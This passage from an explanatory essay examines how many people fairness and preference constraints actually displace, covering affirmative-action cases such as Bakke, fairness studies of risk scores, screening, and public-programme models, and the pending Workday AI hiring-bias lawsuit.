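|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 1974, ordinary route | 2.7% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Davis, 1974, interviewed | 16.2% | 19.2% | 3.7% | 16% |
| Michigan, white applicants with marks like Gratz's | 32% | 39% | 11% | 19% |
| Five colleges, 1989, white applicants with SAT scores of 1200–1249 | 19.3% | 22.5% | 4% | 14% |
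| Five colleges, 1989, white applicants with SAT scores below 1000 | 3.3% | 8.6% | 5% | 62% |
| The 1,000-person example, group A under parity | 10% | 13.3% | 3.7% | 25% |

Liu thought these figures overstated the loss at the five colleges. Black applicants often had several offers and turned some down, so the colleges had to make more offers to fill the same number of seats. Allowing for this lowers the 22.5% figure to 20.6% and the 8.6% figure to 6.7%.

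The last two columns count the same displaced people. In the example, the 20 are a small share of A's rejected applicants but a quarter of the members of A whom the employer would have hired without the constraint. Because the first share is small, a member of A who knows only that they were rejected probably didn't lose the job because of the constraint. The second share measures how much A lost as a group. Liu concentrated on the chance of rejection, which makes every loss look small. White applicants with the lowest SAT scores would have had at least twice the chance of admission without racial preferences, but he called the effect on them marginal because the colleges would still have rejected more than nine in ten.

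### Where the arithmetic stops working

Liu's result depends on places being scarce. Suppose the employer had 500 places instead of 100, and the common cut-off gave 360 of them to A and 140 to B. Parity would give A 300 places and B 200. Of the 300 A applicants rejected under parity, 60, or one in five, would have got a place under the common cut-off. Liu warned that his argument applies less consistently to jobs than to universities, because the numbers of places and applicants vary so much from one job to another.

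A scoring model also distributes the losses differently from an admissions committee. Liu thought that colleges with more places to offer would have taken more white applicants at every level of test scores, because colleges also weigh things like talents and accomplishments. On his account, the preference slightly lowers the chances of a great many people. He was disagreeing with William Bowen and Derek Bok, the former university presidents whose data he used. They had assumed that the displaced white applicants resembled the weakest tenth of the white students who got in.

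An employer that hires strictly by score works the way Bowen and Bok assumed. In that case, the 3.7% is an average across 540 people, of whom 20 certainly lost a job because of parity and 520 certainly didn't. An applicant who can see the employer's list can tell which group they are in, so they have no reason to rely on the average.

Bakke couldn't see such a list, and he probably wasn't displaced at all. The trial court found that he would not have been admitted even without the reserved places. In 1974, 32 rejected applicants had higher ratings than he did, and only 16 places were reserved. His grades and test scores were above the average for students admitted through the ordinary route, so the school had evidently preferred many of them for other reasons. The university at first argued that he would have been rejected anyway, but it dropped the argument when California's highest court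 put the burden of proof on the university. It wanted the US Supreme Court to rule on its admissions policy, and winning on that argument might have prevented a ruling.

Courts have paid little attention to this problem since. According to Glater (2024), the 237 pages of opinions in the Supreme Court's 2023 admissions cases gave causation "scant attention". *Obscuring Asian Penalty with Illusions of Black Bonus* uses Liu's arithmetic to argue that preferences for Black applicants don't explain why colleges reject Asian Americans. On this view, a college that caps Asian American admissions discriminates against Asian Americans whether or not it also favours Black applicants, and ending the preference would not end the cap.

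### Why a small number may not settle the matter

Twenty people who lose jobs because of their race have the same legal complaint as 2,000 would. An employer that turned away 20 Black applicants because they were Black could not defend itself by pointing to 500 others it would have rejected anyway. Liu doesn't dispute that discrimination can be wrong even when few people lose by it.

Liu also accepts that someone can have a complaint without having been displaced. In 1995 the University of Georgia required white applicants to have an SAT score of at least 980 and a grade average of at least 2.5, but asked Black applicants for only 800 and 2.0. Kirby Tracy, who was white, had a score of 830 and an average of 3.47. The university would have admitted him if he had been Black, but a court found that it would have rejected him under a race-neutral policy. It had still held him to a higher standard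 because of his race. The Supreme Court has said that being unable to compete "on an equal footing" is enough of an injury to let someone challenge a preference. Under the law as Liu described it, most people in this position could not claim damages.

In the 1,000-person example, suppose 130 members of A score above the lower cut-off that the employer uses for B. Sixty of them get places and 20 are displaced. The other 50, like Tracy, would have been hired as members of B but not under a common cut-off. The remaining 470 members of A would have been rejected either way. Liu estimated that roughly half of the rejected white applicants in Bowen and Bok's study belonged to this last group, and he thought they had no standing to sue.

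Which count matters depends on the moral argument. Newton objected to the double standard itself, which gives the 50 the same complaint as the 20. Simon's objection, that a few people have to make up for wrongs they didn't commit, applies mainly to the 20. Dworkin allowed a preference if the community gained enough and no lighter burden would achieve that gain, so the number of people affected is part of the justification. The number also matters legally, because courts applying strict scrutiny consider how heavy a burden a preference places on other people.

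### What a constraint costs the decision-maker

An employer's own loss from a constraint depends on how many people change places and how much their prospects differ:

loss = number displaced × (average chance of success of those displaced − average chance of success of their replacements)

So far the example has treated everyone selected as equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the chance of doing the job well falls by 0.2 percentage points with each place down either group's ranking, and that the two groups' chances are equal at the common cut-off. Equal opportunity displaces five people, who are on average one percentage point more likely to succeed than their replacements, so the employer can expect 0.05 fewer good recruits. Demographic parity displaces 20 people, with an average difference of four points, so the employer can expect 0.8 fewer. The loss is 16 times as large for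 four times as many displaced people because the employer has to go further from the cut-off in both groups. A mild constraint can therefore cause very little loss even when a strict one would cause a large loss.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied a case where the costs can be serious: whether to detain defendants who are awaiting trial. They measured the value of a rule as

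value = E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)]

E means the average over all defendants. Y is 1 for someone who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for anyone else. d(X) is the probability that the rule detains a person with recorded characteristics X. The constant c is the cost of detaining one person, as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one violent crime. Without a constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race.

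They proved that the best rule has a separate cut-off for each race if it must detain the same share of each race's defendants, or the same share of those in each race who would not commit a violent crime. In one of their illustrations, a court detains white defendants whose risk is at least 10% and Black defendants whose risk is at least 20%. If detention is justified only when the risk is at least 15%, the court detains a white defendant with a 12% risk without justification and releases a Black defendant with an 18% risk who should have been detained. The white defendant loses their freedom because of the constraint, and the public faces a greater risk of violence.

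Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records from Broward County, Florida, and found that a fairness constraint could substantially reduce public safety, while a single cut-off for everyone could produce stark racial disparities. An earlier analysis of COMPAS, a risk score used there, had shown that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled Black people as risky more than twice as often as white people. The constraint therefore harms some people and spares others, and both groups include people who never reoffended.

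### Four programmes where fairness cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a much more encouraging result. They studied four cases in which a programme has to choose whom to help. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people who were likely to return to jail. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to reach 10,000 students who might drop out. San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to check all 4,500 of its rental properties each year. The fourth case was a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 appeals, based on public data from a charity that raises money for classrooms.

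In each case, the researchers trained many models on past records. They chose a separate cut-off for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of people in need in every group, a standard called equal opportunity, without changing the total number it helped. They then tested the cut-offs on later records, which is a harder test than using the data they were chosen on, because populations and policies change.

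Without the adjustment, the programmes reached some groups far more often than others. In Kansas, the share of white people in need whom the selected models identified was 40% to 100% higher than the share for Black people, depending on the year. Using a separate cut-off for each group brought the two rates close together, though the results for Hispanic people were less steady. Across all four cases, the adjustment changed the share of chosen people or properties that needed attention by no more than one percentage point. In a closer analysis of Kansas, that share fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points, or less than one person in a list of 500.

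None of the unadjusted models in that closer look had a small gap, so choosing the one with the smallest gap from several equally accurate models might have reduced the inequality but would not have eliminated it.

The two studies are compatible. Rodolfa and colleagues used equal opportunity, often a milder condition than equal detention rates, in programmes where prediction is difficult. In Kansas, 12% of people returned to jail within a year. The model did a little over four times as well as choosing at random, so about half of the people it picked would have returned. When predictions are this uncertain, people on either side of a cut-off probably have similar needs, so exchanging them makes little difference to accuracy. Lipton and colleagues likewise reached nearly equal admission rates while losing less than one point of accuracy.

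A fairness constraint can take places from some people even when the programme still reaches almost as many people in need. The list is fixed at 500, so each person added displaces someone else. Rodolfa and colleagues measured how many people in need the programme reached, not how many individuals were exchanged. Their result gives displaced people some reassurance that their places went to others in about equal need, but a person who returns to jail without the help they would have received is still worse off.

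*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a small drop in the total benefit comes with a large change in who benefits. It simulates a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents, some of whom would otherwise miss their hearings and risk arrest. As in Boston, Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximize court appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710 extra appearances.

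The city loses 20 appearances, or less than 3%. But white residents' share of the rides falls from about 70% to 50%, so they lose over a quarter of their rides unless the city can afford more. Officials who looked only at appearances would miss most of the effect on individuals. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't endorse either policy, because the choice depends on how much the city values an even distribution.

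### When every group loses

An employer could also equalise selection rates by leaving jobs empty. In the 1,000-person example, it could keep B's 20 places and cut A's from 80 to 30, selecting 5% of each group. This would displace 50 members of A without giving B any more places. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. New Haven did something similar when it discarded its exam results and promoted nobody. A condition that only compares the groups' rates permits this, so an employer that wants to rule it out has to add a second condition, such as filling every vacancy.

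In medical screening, a fairness constraint can harm people in both groups even when nothing is scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used American health survey data on 18,000 adults to predict who had diabetes. Earlier research suggested that a test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%, which includes 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Testing 85% of every group instead would mean raising the cut-off to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lowering it to about 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white patients would be tested when their risk is too low to justify it.

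An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a useful test, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk would take one that probably isn't worth the time and money. Asian patients are the advantaged group here only because doctors would otherwise test more of them, and they need more tests. The missed test doesn't go to someone who needs it more, as a job denied to one applicant might.

Equal opportunity causes a similar problem. With a single risk cut-off of 1.5%, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Raising the Asian cut-off to 2.5% and lowering the white one to 0.9% makes both figures 0.7%. Doctors would then find a few more white patients with diabetes, but they would have to test many people at low risk and would miss more Asian patients.

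Ignoring race can also harm patients. A model without data on race or ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Under that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have one they were better off without. These results support accurate predictions rather than preferences, and they are evidence against both equal rates and race-blind models. The argument applies less directly to a hiring model trained on biased ratings.

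### Constraints that harm the group they are meant to help

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show that a constraint can also fail if a regulator misjudges what people gain from a decision. They define a group's welfare as

W(group) = average of v × c over the group's members

where c is a person's chance of getting a loan and v is what the loan is worth to them. Demographic parity equalises welfare only if every loan is worth the same to everyone. Equal opportunity, suitably scaled, assumes that a loan has value only for people who will repay it.

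Suppose a bank lends to 50% of group B and 40% of group A, but members of A have nowhere else to borrow, so a loan is worth 2 units of welfare to each of them and 1 to each member of B. Average welfare is then 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, so B is worse off even though it gets loans more often. A regulator that sees only the approval rates will think that A needs help. If it imposes parity and the bank settles on 45% for both groups, B's average welfare falls to 0.45.

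Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a constraint helps the disadvantaged group as long as the regulator correctly identifies that group, even if its estimates of what loans are worth are otherwise inaccurate. They also cite Hu and Chen's finding that tightening a constraint could leave both groups worse off.

Rules that withhold information can also hurt the groups their supporters want to protect. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite Doleac and Hansen's 2016 study of "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from seeing applicants' criminal records. The study found that these policies reduced the chances of getting a job for minorities that already faced discrimination.

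### The suit against Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software also concerns harm to disadvantaged groups. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias, but Workday denies this.

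The judge rejected the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported a further ruling that the company must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age-discrimination claim. Judge Rita Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

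The plaintiffs have much the same difficulty with causation as Bakke. They cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore have been rejected whatever software the employers used. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also says employers configure the tools themselves and make the final decisions.

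These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. Similar outcomes at the two sets of employers would not rule out discrimination, since a tool could lower one group's chances by a few percentage points while most of its members were rejected as before. The plaintiffs would have to compare selection rates across many applicants to detect such an effect. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages and declined to give an opinion on causation.
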